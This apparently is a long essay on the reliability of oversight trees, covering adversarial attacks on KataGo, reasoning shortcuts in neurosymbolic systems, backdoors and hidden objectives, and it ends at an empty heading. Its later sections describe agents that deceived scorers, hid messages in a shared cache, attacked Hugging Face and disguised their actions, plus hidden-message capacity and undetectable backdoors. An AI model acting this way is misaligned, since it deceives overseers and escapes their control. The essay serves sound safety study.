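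KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. He suggested that the network learned a simple way to count the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to replace it with a correct but more complicated method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happened. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, he added that rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, and that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them.

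A network can misjudge rare positions even when no attacker has chosen them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a different network on a textbook problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture some stones. The network rated one position from the problem 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The study calls the network's estimates inaccurate and suggests that the pattern may be too rare in the training data. An author looking for hard problems had selected this one.

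### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

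| Version of KataGo, or other Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

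The attackers differ from row to row, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker defence. For example, the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. The developers added positions from that attack to the training data, but Tseng and colleagues found another attacker that beat the next version in more than half of games.

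They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason when a rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from taking a stone back. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu's explanation is that the rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

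For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo won nearly all its games against the first eight attackers, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made KataGo harder to beat. All these attackers used rings, in variations that hardly matter to a human player. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

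The third defence tested whether the fault was in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but a program built on one lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes both designs. In games starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat the mixed network 23.9% of the time, against 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and attackers trained that way broke the other defences.

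Tseng and colleagues suggested training a player against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a two-player game. These methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but an opponent trained against any of these players still ended up winning more than half the time.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary games, which were not where the problem lay. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the developer, still lists circular groups among Go programs' weaknesses.

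### From Go to oversight trees

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be a favourable case for robustness. KataGo plays far better than people, its opponent can only make legal moves, and it trained against an opponent that was trying to win. A vision model has none of these advantages. If KataGo can still have a blind spot that a beginner could learn to avoid, a high test score doesn't show that a vision model has no blind spots.

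The Go results apply most directly to trees in which something trains against the primitive step. Debaters who argue thousands of cases before the same learned judge have about as much access to it as the attacker had to KataGo. When a drone films ordinary landings, nothing is training against its vision model. The same is true of KataGo in normal games of Go, which it nearly always wins.

Exploitation may also be harder to notice in an oversight tree than in Go. A game of Go ends with a score, so everyone could see that KataGo had lost. When a debater wins by exploiting a judge's blind spot, the verdict is recorded as correct, and training rewards the debater for it.

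On the other hand, KataGo plays alone, while a judge in a debate also hears from the other side. An honest debater can point out that a ring is in danger or that there is a boot in the corner of frame 41. This helps if the judge can use the warning. A person probably could, but a network that misreads the boot may misread it again when someone points to it. An overseer can also put off a decision, whereas KataGo must move every turn with the network it has. The officer can send a doubtful frame to a colleague or check a thermal camera, but she first has to know that the frame is doubtful, and KataGo's 99% confidence suggests that she can't learn this from the model's own certainty.

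The aggregator also matters. One blunder can lose a game of Go, but an intruder who stands on the pad throughout the film has to fool the vision model in at least 50 frames under Rule B, and in all 99 under Rule A. That is hard to do by luck, but much easier with a jacket whose pattern fools the model, because a pattern that works in frame 41 will probably work in the other frames too.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, and that the difficulty comes from attackers who adapt. If the officer's simple filter happens to pass on all the crouching technicians, she can probably solve the problem by retraining the vision model on pictures of them, since technicians don't choose their overalls to fool it. But if trained debaters have learned to bring up those frames, the same retraining removes one way to win, and further training will reward them for exploiting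 any other mistake the judge still makes.

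## Correct final answers from wrongly learned concepts

KataGo's attackers searched for mistakes that its network already made. A primitive step can also learn the wrong concept when nobody is attacking it, because several interpretations of the same input can lead to the same final answer. Developers who check only that answer can't tell the interpretations apart.

The best-studied cases come from neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network turns an image or a text into concepts, such as "red light", and fixed rules derive an answer from them. Anyone can read the rules, but the network is opaque, so the system amounts to a small decomposition tree with learned primitive steps. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that developers usually train such systems on final answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. Whoever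 writes the rules names the concepts, and nothing guarantees that the output called "red light" responds to red lights.

### Pedestrians and red lights

In a simplified driving task, a network takes a camera image and estimates the probability that it shows a pedestrian and the probability that it shows a red light. The rule is to stop if either is present and otherwise go. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. One common design adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to "stop", which here gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct answer more probable. Swapping the two estimates would still give 0.92, so training doesn't favour the correct version.

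Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β(c) the answer that the rules derive from a combination c. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

- α(g) differs from g for at least one g,
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training, and
- the network is able to learn α.

The general definition also allows α to return probabilities instead of a single combination. It also covers a network that misreads only combinations absent from its training data.

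A network that always swaps pedestrians and red lights meets this definition and makes no mistakes in training, however many images are used. Suppose its developers install it in an ambulance, which in an emergency may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule, true concepts | Ambulance rule, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
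| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives on when someone is in the road. The network's explanations were already false under the ordinary rule, because it reported a red light when a car stopped for a pedestrian.

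Swapping is one of many shortcuts. Three combinations lead to "stop", and for each of them the network could report any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 ways to get every answer right, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the rule also requires a green light before the car may go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. More training images don't help, because these shortcuts give the right answer for every possible scene.

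### Which confusions go unnoticed

An arithmetic example shows how the rules and the training examples determine what a network can confuse. In a standard test, a network reads two handwritten digits, and training provides only their sum. Suppose the only examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Marconato and colleagues show that two more examples rule out every such misreading. Two 5s with the sum 10 force the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. A 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then force it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

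If training includes every pair of the ten digits and the network reads each digit separately, it can get every sum right only by reading the digits correctly. A network that takes in both images at once could still report the two digits in the wrong order and get the right sum. With other rules, even a network that reads each digit separately can learn the wrong concepts. For example, if the task is only to tell whether two handwritten digits differ, and each is a 0 or a 1, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always answer correctly.

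*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces such ambiguities to symmetries in the rules. In its example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each exactly once. The first and last digits must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. The first image can then be read as any of the four digits, which fixes the last, and the middle images can take the remaining two digits in either order. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid readings, 7 of which are shortcuts. Revealing the first digit leaves two valid readings, and also revealing a middle digit leaves only the correct one.

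Takemura and colleagues show that shortcuts can exist even when no two values can be swapped. For example, three images might show 0, 1 and 2, with a rule that each value is one more than the value before it and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 satisfies it. A label for one image would be enough to detect this error.

They then used a logic program to search for alternative readings in eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000. When several outputs could share a value, the four tasks with handwritten digits had between 1 and 35 alternative readings. The other four, two about geometric objects and two about driving, reached the limit. Each search took about half a second or less, although no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in the worst case. The driving figures come from a handful of synthetic examples, so a full training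 set would rule out more readings. Even so, in one driving task the researchers had to specify the meaning of all 21 outputs by hand before their repair method removed the ambiguity.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) later corrected the analysis of symmetries. Takemura and colleagues had defined a symmetry as one exchange of values applied to all outputs. This works for digits but not for tasks that mix colours, shapes and sizes, since a colour can't change places with a shape. Forcing all the values into lists of equal length made 90.91% of the pairs of valid readings in one task look unrelated by any symmetry, and the result depended on the order in which a file listed the attributes. When Xu allowed each output its own exchanges, the figure fell to 0%. Two shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry are the same failure, so a developer who misidentifies the symmetries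 will misjudge how many separate problems there are. The correction doesn't change the counts above, which came from listing the valid readings directly.

### What trained networks learned

A network won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one is possible, but neural module networks gave an early example of the problem. These systems assemble a network for each question out of learned parts with names such as "find" and "count". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) examined what the parts produced on questions about photographs and passages of text. The parts often didn't do what their names described, even though the systems answered many questions correctly. Supervising the parts' intermediate outputs during training, and choosing their designs more carefully, made them much more faithful with little loss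 of accuracy.

Xu's experiments suggest that the structure of the rules predicts where shortcuts appear. Xu trained networks on several arithmetic tasks, ten times each, and found 94 cases in 40,000 evaluations in which a network misread the digits but reached the right answer. All 94 shortcuts occurred where the correct answer was a product of zero. Zero times anything is zero, so the answer doesn't determine the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the shortcuts occurred with products of 7 instead.

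However, 94 in 40,000 is only about 0.2%, and most of those cases were probably ordinary misreadings that happened not to change the final answer. Independent errors at the networks' usual rates would have produced about 6.2 such cases per round of training, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed. Training on final answers therefore seems to have increased the number of cases by about half. The conditions were also favourable, with clear images and rules that leave little room for confusion.

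*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) found wrong concepts behind many correct answers. It compared networks trained through a fixed program with general-purpose models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, that received only a prompt and passed their readings to a program. The trained networks were ahead by 11 percentage points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. The prompted models were ahead by 39 points on family relationships described in a text and 15 on questions about pictures of simple objects.

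Stein and colleagues then looked at the questions that only the trained system got right. Its concepts were correct in none of these cases for family relationships, in 14% for pictures of objects and in 16% for leaves. The leaf program identifies a plant by the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. Human raters disagreed with the trained network about the edge in 58.8% of the cases they judged and about the shape in 60.0%. They hardly agreed with each other about texture, so the photographs may not show it clearly enough to judge.

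These percentages cover only questions on which the prompted model failed, so they don't measure how often the trained networks' concepts were wrong overall. But they show that a lead in accuracy can come largely from wrong concepts. The program itself may also be at fault, a cause that the formal definition leaves out. In one story, the prompted model extracted the correct relationships, but the program couldn't derive an answer from them. The trained network falsely reported that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then gave the right answer. Training on final answers can therefore reward a false reading when the program's rules have a gap.

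Stein and colleagues conclude that prompted models should replace specially trained ones. A prompted model learns what "pedestrian" means from a huge range of pictures and captions, so one set of driving rules has less influence on the concept. But Marconato and colleagues point out that these models can also fail to identify basic visual concepts. Leading models' persistent errors on easy pictures, such as the fox glancing to the left, support this point.

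### A tree trained on its verdicts

The same problem can arise in amplified oversight if developers train a whole tree on its final answers. Christiano and colleagues avoided it in their puzzle experiments by supplying the correct primitive answers, but final answers are often easier to obtain. For example, the safety officer might have reports on which landings were unsafe but no labels for individual frames. The officer might then train the vision model through Rule A, under which a landing is unsafe if any frame shows a person.

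The model labels each frame separately, so it can't mix up two frames. It also can't swap "person" and "clear", because a film with nobody in it would then count as unsafe. But a correct verdict is weak evidence that the individual frames were labelled correctly. Suppose everyone who crosses the pad walks from the edge to the centre and back, and the model recognises people only at the centre. It judges every landing correctly but mislabels most of the frames that show someone. If the officer then relaxes the rule so that a landing is unsafe only when at least five frames show a person, the model may pass landings it used to reject. It will also miss anyone who stays at the edge.

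Marconato and colleagues review a theorem whose guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose one network reads k inputs separately and, when all k inputs show the same concept, the rules give a different answer for each concept. The network's error rate on single inputs is then at most on the order of the k-th root of its error rate on final answers. Ignoring the theorem's constant, a 1% error rate on sums of two digits allows an error rate of about 10% on the digits, and a 1% error rate on verdicts from 99 frames allows about 95% of the frame labels to be wrong. This is a worst case, and a real model might do much better, but the officer couldn't conclude that from the verdicts.

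Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if people need only accurate final answers and the conditions stay the same. An overseer usually needs more. If someone challenges the verdict on a landing, the officer will look up which frames the model labelled "person". She may also use the same model in another tree with a different rule. The theorems about debate and spot checks don't protect her, because they take the labels as given.

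The danger is greater if the rule that combines the answers is also learned. The network and the rule can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out, which Marconato and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. Joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones. Labelling the concepts may correct the network but leave the wrong rule in place. In iterated amplification, the model H′ learns to combine answers by imitating a person, which gives it a separate training signal. That protection would weaken if developers later trained H′ and the answering model together for correct final answers.

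### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. For the drone this is fairly easy, since a person can look at a few hundred frames and record who is on the pad. Takemura and colleagues' examples suggest that very few labels may be enough, but their analysis assumes that a network classifies every image of a given digit in the same way. A real vision model can recognise people who are standing but miss those who are crouching, and labelling frames of standing people doesn't correct that error.

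Labelling becomes expensive when a network judges many concepts together. Marconato and colleagues write that, in the worst case, developers would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, as in one of the driving benchmarks, there are more than a million combinations. Having the network read each object separately reduces that number, but in a street scene another model must first find the objects, and that model also makes mistakes. Developers can also have a general-purpose model write the labels, which saves money but passes on that model's errors.

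Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. The ambulance rule could serve as a second task for the driving network. If training includes all four scenes under both rules, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The network can no longer classify a scene with only a pedestrian as one with only a red light. It can still detect a red light that isn't there, or miss one that is, whenever a pedestrian is present, because both rules then require the car to stop.

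An extra task can easily leave some shortcuts in place. In the example with the sums 9 and 5, also asking which digit is larger excludes the shortcut described earlier, but a network can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead and state that this leaves only the correct reading. With just these two examples, however, a network could still read every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4, since neither sums nor products depend on order. Asking for the sum and the difference would settle all four digits. Each extra task also needs its own correct answers, and researchers have no general method for finding tasks that remove every shortcut.

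Prototypes require fewer labels. Developers choose a few labelled examples of each concept and average the network's internal representations of them. The network then assigns a new image to the concept whose average is closest. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, if the images of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's representation. But an image of a technician in grey overalls crouching on grey concrete may well lie closer to the average for an empty pad than to the average for a person. The officer could add a prototype for crouching figures, but only if she already knew they were a problem.

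Marconato and colleagues' overview lists four remedies that researchers have tried on a benchmark of dashcam images, and none removed all the shortcuts. Two of the four, concept labels and prototypes, had succeeded on simpler tasks with digits and geometric objects.

If shortcuts remain, the system can at least flag uncertain concepts. The bears method trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, to give correct final answers while differing as much as possible in their concepts. One network may label every pedestrian a red light, and another may do the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty about both concepts but not about green lights, on which all the networks agree.

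A single network usually can't express this kind of doubt without losing accuracy. Suppose only a pedestrian is on the road, and the network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each. If it treats them as independent, it gives a probability of one quarter to neither being present, and the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75. Training therefore pushes the network towards a confident reading, right or wrong. In the ensemble, members can be confident in different readings and all still answer "stop". A newer method, NeSyDM, gets a similar effect from one model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those before it.

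An ensemble can make labelling more efficient, because developers can label the most uncertain concepts first, but it doesn't correct any concept itself. Marconato and colleagues report that using the ensemble's uncertainty works better than using a single network's. But the networks can share errors. If the training films never show anyone crouching in grey, all ten networks may label such a frame "clear", and the officer would have no reason to choose it for labelling.

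## Whether a primitive step can be misaligned or sabotaged

A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights can cause an accident, but it isn't working against anyone. Some researchers worry about a step whose false answers serve a purpose. A false "clear" on frame 41 could come about in any of these ways:

- The model is wrong. It never learned to recognise a technician crouching in grey, and its mistakes depend on what the picture shows.
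- The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim the overseer doesn't share. Its false labels depend on what they would achieve, so it might label the technician correctly in a test and falsely on a landing that matters.
- Someone has tampered with the model. Its false labels depend on a signal that the tamperer chose, such as a pattern on a jacket. Researchers call this kind of planted behaviour a backdoor.

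Misalignment and tampering can overlap. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a hidden objective as one that a model pursues in many settings and generally doesn't disclose when asked, and a secret loyalty as an objective that favours a particular actor and activates on a private trigger. Someone who plants a secret loyalty has tampered with the model and given it an aim.

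The officer needs to know which fault the model has, because the remedies differ. More labelled pictures of crouching technicians will probably correct an ordinary error. They won't correct a model that labels such pictures properly whenever nothing is at stake, and they won't expose a backdoor unless one of the pictures contains the trigger.

### Four premises

The argument that a primitive step could work against the overseer has four premises:

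1. The model can represent an aim other than giving the right answer.
2. It can tell when a false answer would serve that aim.
3. Its answers can influence the final result enough to matter.
4. Where one answer isn't enough, separate calls to the model can act together.

Misalignment and sabotage are more plausible in some models than in others. Suppose the officer can choose between a small image classifier, trained only on labelled frames of landing pads, and a general multimodal model, trained on a wide range of text and pictures. She asks both whether a person is on the pad in frame 41, and both answer with one word.

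### Having an aim and knowing when to act on it

Training rewarded the small classifier for matching labels one frame at a time, a task that doesn't require representing officers, landings or verdicts. Even Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than most researchers, doesn't worry about much stronger systems of this kind. A comment on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* quotes him as saying that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, doesn't reflect on itself and has no general model of the world.

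A general model can represent aims, and researchers have trained language models to pursue hidden ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight versions of the language model Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from UK AISI. One silently assumes that the user is a woman, adjusts its advice accordingly and denies doing so. Another steers users away from requests that would increase animal suffering and conceals why. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) added a small set of weights to models from two families, making them promote a fictional dessert brand on the intended prompts but not on ordinary ones.

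Planting an aim doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 language models that other researchers had built with hidden tendencies. Only seven showed their tendency on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Asking a model about its aims isn't a reliable way to learn them, since *Did you lie?* (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter model with a known hidden objective gave unreliable reports about itself.

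In all these cases, researchers deliberately gave the models the aim. They also worked with language models, so applying the results to a model that looks at frames is an inference. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows models adopting an aim that nobody had assigned. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed on site, agents with impossible tasks tried to deceive the program that would score them.

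The second premise is about timing. The small classifier sees one frame and has no information about the rule that will combine the labels or whether the frame belongs to a test. A general model can find clues in the question itself. One of the models in *Telling FIBS* answers mathematical questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and another gives uncritical praise only when the user seems to work for the AI company Anthropic. A prompt that mentions the date, the site and the purpose of the check would give a model many more clues.

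A model can also misjudge whether cheating would work. The ExploitGym agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. They reasoned at length about when to cheat, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so submitting the flags would have worked.

### How much an answer can carry

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels can carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of text at eight bits each. But a model could use all of that capacity only by ignoring the pictures. If it has to keep 99% of its labels correct, it can send a message only by choosing which 100 to falsify. That choice can encode about 800 bits, or 100 characters. If every label has to be correct, the model can't send anything.

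A paragraph describing a frame, by contrast, can be worded in many accurate ways. If the model can choose between two equally natural wordings at 20 points, it can hide 20 bits without saying anything false.

| What the model returns | Bits per call | Characters over 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| A label, all correct | 0 | 0 |
| A label, 1% false | 0.08 | 100 |
| A label, chosen regardless of the picture | 1 | 1,250 |
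| An accurate paragraph with 20 free choices of wording | 20 | 25,000 |
| Any 100 words from a list of 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1.25 million |

These are upper limits. A hidden message also needs a reader who knows how to decode it, which for the false labels means knowing which ones are false.

Even a low-capacity label can have a large influence, since a single false "clear" can make Rule A pass an unsafe landing. But a paragraph can also explain a plan or persuade its reader, which labels can't easily do, especially if the aggregator is itself a language model that may follow instructions in the text. If an officer asks for a description instead of a label, she gets more to check, but she also gives the model more ways to influence the result.

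In a large tree, a harmful answer may also be very rare. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, where an attacker can corrupt the output through a billion of them, or one in a million. A model that imitates the human workers could behave honestly except for a one-in-a-million chance of sending a harmful message. Each comparison with a real person's answer would shift the odds against the model by only one part in a million, so it would take about seven million comparisons to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. These numbers are invented. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number of comparisons per bad model could be enough under plausible assumptions, but he described finding the method as a tricky mathematical problem.

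### Acting together across calls

Copies of a model can act together without communicating, as when a patterned jacket causes an error in every frame. Coordination is hard without a shared signal. If each copy deliberately mislabelled frames at random 1% of the time, the copies would almost never produce the 50 false labels needed to defeat Rule B.

Copies need a communication channel to cooperate in more elaborate ways, by dividing up work or reacting to each other. OpenAI intended to isolate the ExploitGym agents from one another, but the agents shared Artifactory, a store from which they could install software packages, and discovered they could leave messages by creating directories in its cache. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that used this channel and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,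 mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The board let the agents do things that none could have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would inform the group, and some set up programs that reported back after the agents had stopped running. The messages also outlasted the agents' memory. When the system reset an agent's workspace, the agent returned to an earlier state but could still read what it had written on the board.

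The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and couldn't query the main model involved. But they had the raw messages, so there's little doubt that agents in supposedly separate environments cooperated on a large scale.

This is strong evidence for the fourth premise when the step is an agent with tools, but weak evidence when it is a classifier. The ExploitGym agents ran for days, could write to shared storage and had a common motive for cheating. The officer's vision model receives a frame, returns a label and stops, so it can't search for a hidden channel between calls. The record of its answers is also safer because it can't alter the officer's log, whereas around 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained actions that agents had successfully disguised.

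A general model without tools lies somewhere in between. If each call starts afresh with only one frame, the model has no memory either. But if the officer includes the model's description of frame 40 in the question about frame 41, to help it follow the movement, that description can carry hidden information to the next call. Shared caches and old answers used as training data can do the same. Whether separate calls can act together therefore depends partly on how the tree passes information between them.

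### Backdoors that tests can't find

A tamperer doesn't need the model to have most of what the four premises require. She supplies the aim, chooses when to act, and can show the same signal in every frame. The model only has to produce false labels, so even the small classifier is capable enough.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a client may be unable to detect such tampering. In the paper's setting, a company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any input slightly to get the answer it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

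What they proved depends on how much the client can see:

- If the client can only submit inputs and read the answers, an undetectable backdoor is possible in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, it isn't feasible to find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original.
- If the client also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It also assumes that particular mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Within these limits, the backdoor stays hidden even if the client dictates the training method.

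Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may contain a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The model is right 90% of the time, but its maker could still charge tax evaders for a tiny change, such as another way of writing their address, that gets a return approved. The paper also shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them.

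The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any given supplier has made one. They also assume that the attacker can directly edit the numbers that make up an input. Someone with access to the drone's video files could make those edits, but an intruder on the pad would have to produce them by changing what the camera films, which is probably much harder.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) later extended the guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which are closer to the models people use. They proved that telling a tampered network from a clean one is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. The clean network in this comparison is a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, so an officer who had the original weights could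 see that something had changed, but not whether the change was more than noise. In tests on small images, the tampering also reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which she might notice if she knew how well the clean model performs. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from examiners with unlimited computing power, apart from a small margin of error. The proof covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which differs from changing a label with a slight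 edit. The paper also reports that, in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that exploit the model more strongly than the key holder's do, so the key gives its owner no special power.

Planting such a backdoor may not take much expertise. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reproduced one of the 2022 constructions with ordinary scientific software. Its tests found no sign that the backdoor was detectable, but no test can establish the unproven mathematical assumption behind it. For large language models, Choudhary and colleagues mention a proof that applies when the examiner has the weights, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

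Attackers who can only poison the training data are limited in how well they can hide a trigger rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, the same training can teach it to a defender, so a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender first needs representative examples of the trigger, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. The result therefore applies to reconstructing a known backdoor, not to the officer's problem of finding out whether there is one.

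### Well-behaved parts and a badly behaved whole

A tree of steps can work against its overseer even if every step is accurate, aligned and free of tampering. Christiano expects copies of a cooperative person to cooperate, but he warned that the group they form may not behave well, and he described two ways this could happen.

Selection among ideas is one way a large group could become misaligned. Some messages get passed on more than others, and the ones that spread most may not be the ones that help the user. Over time, the group could come to serve a pattern that no member chose.

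Harmless questions can also add up to a harmful search. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Together, these questions make an agent that pursues a fixed account of the user's values and has no reason to accept correction if that account is wrong.

In the drone's case, a planning tree might include the question of what the officer wants, with the answer "landings that pass the check". The next question might be which flight path passes most often. The honest answer could be a path on which the camera never shows the edge of the pad, where people usually stand. The resulting plan would hide people from the officer even though the vision model labels every frame correctly.

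Yudkowsky compared the one-day workers in his Hessian-free optimisation example to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers Chinese messages by following written rules, without understanding Chinese. If the messages are restaurant orders, the man's own taste in food doesn't affect what the room orders. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought that making groups more reliable and harder to attack would probably solve the selection problem. Solving the harmful search problem also requires the human operator to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, which Christiano considered an open theoretical problem.

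### Training under inspection

A model trained by iterated amplification might match its team's answers while developing an aim the team doesn't have. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* analyses several ways the team could guard against this by inspecting the model it trains.

With intermittent oversight, the team inspects the model whenever the target of imitation changes, using tools that reveal the model's internal workings and searching for inputs that make it misbehave. The team is at least as capable as whatever the model was learning to imitate. But the model may have become deceptive since the last inspection and begun to hide it, and hiding deception may be easier than detecting it. Training might also never produce a network that the tools can make clear enough to pass inspection.

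Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the training signal. The model learns both to imitate the team and to lower the team's estimate of the chance that it will do something catastrophic. This could steer the model away from deception before any develops, but the model could also learn to pass the inspection without becoming safe. That risk is greater in a third variant, which replaces imitation with approval, because a model rewarded for the team's approval has a direct incentive to fool the human on the team.

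Hubinger suggests the team could look for myopia, a simpler property than honesty. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the team would say, and not by the output's consequences. If the vision model chooses each frame's label only by how well the label matches the picture, that standard gives no reason for it to treat an important landing differently. It is uncertain whether inspectors could verify myopia in a large network, and the proposals rest on argument rather than experiments.

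### Whether narrow steps are harmless

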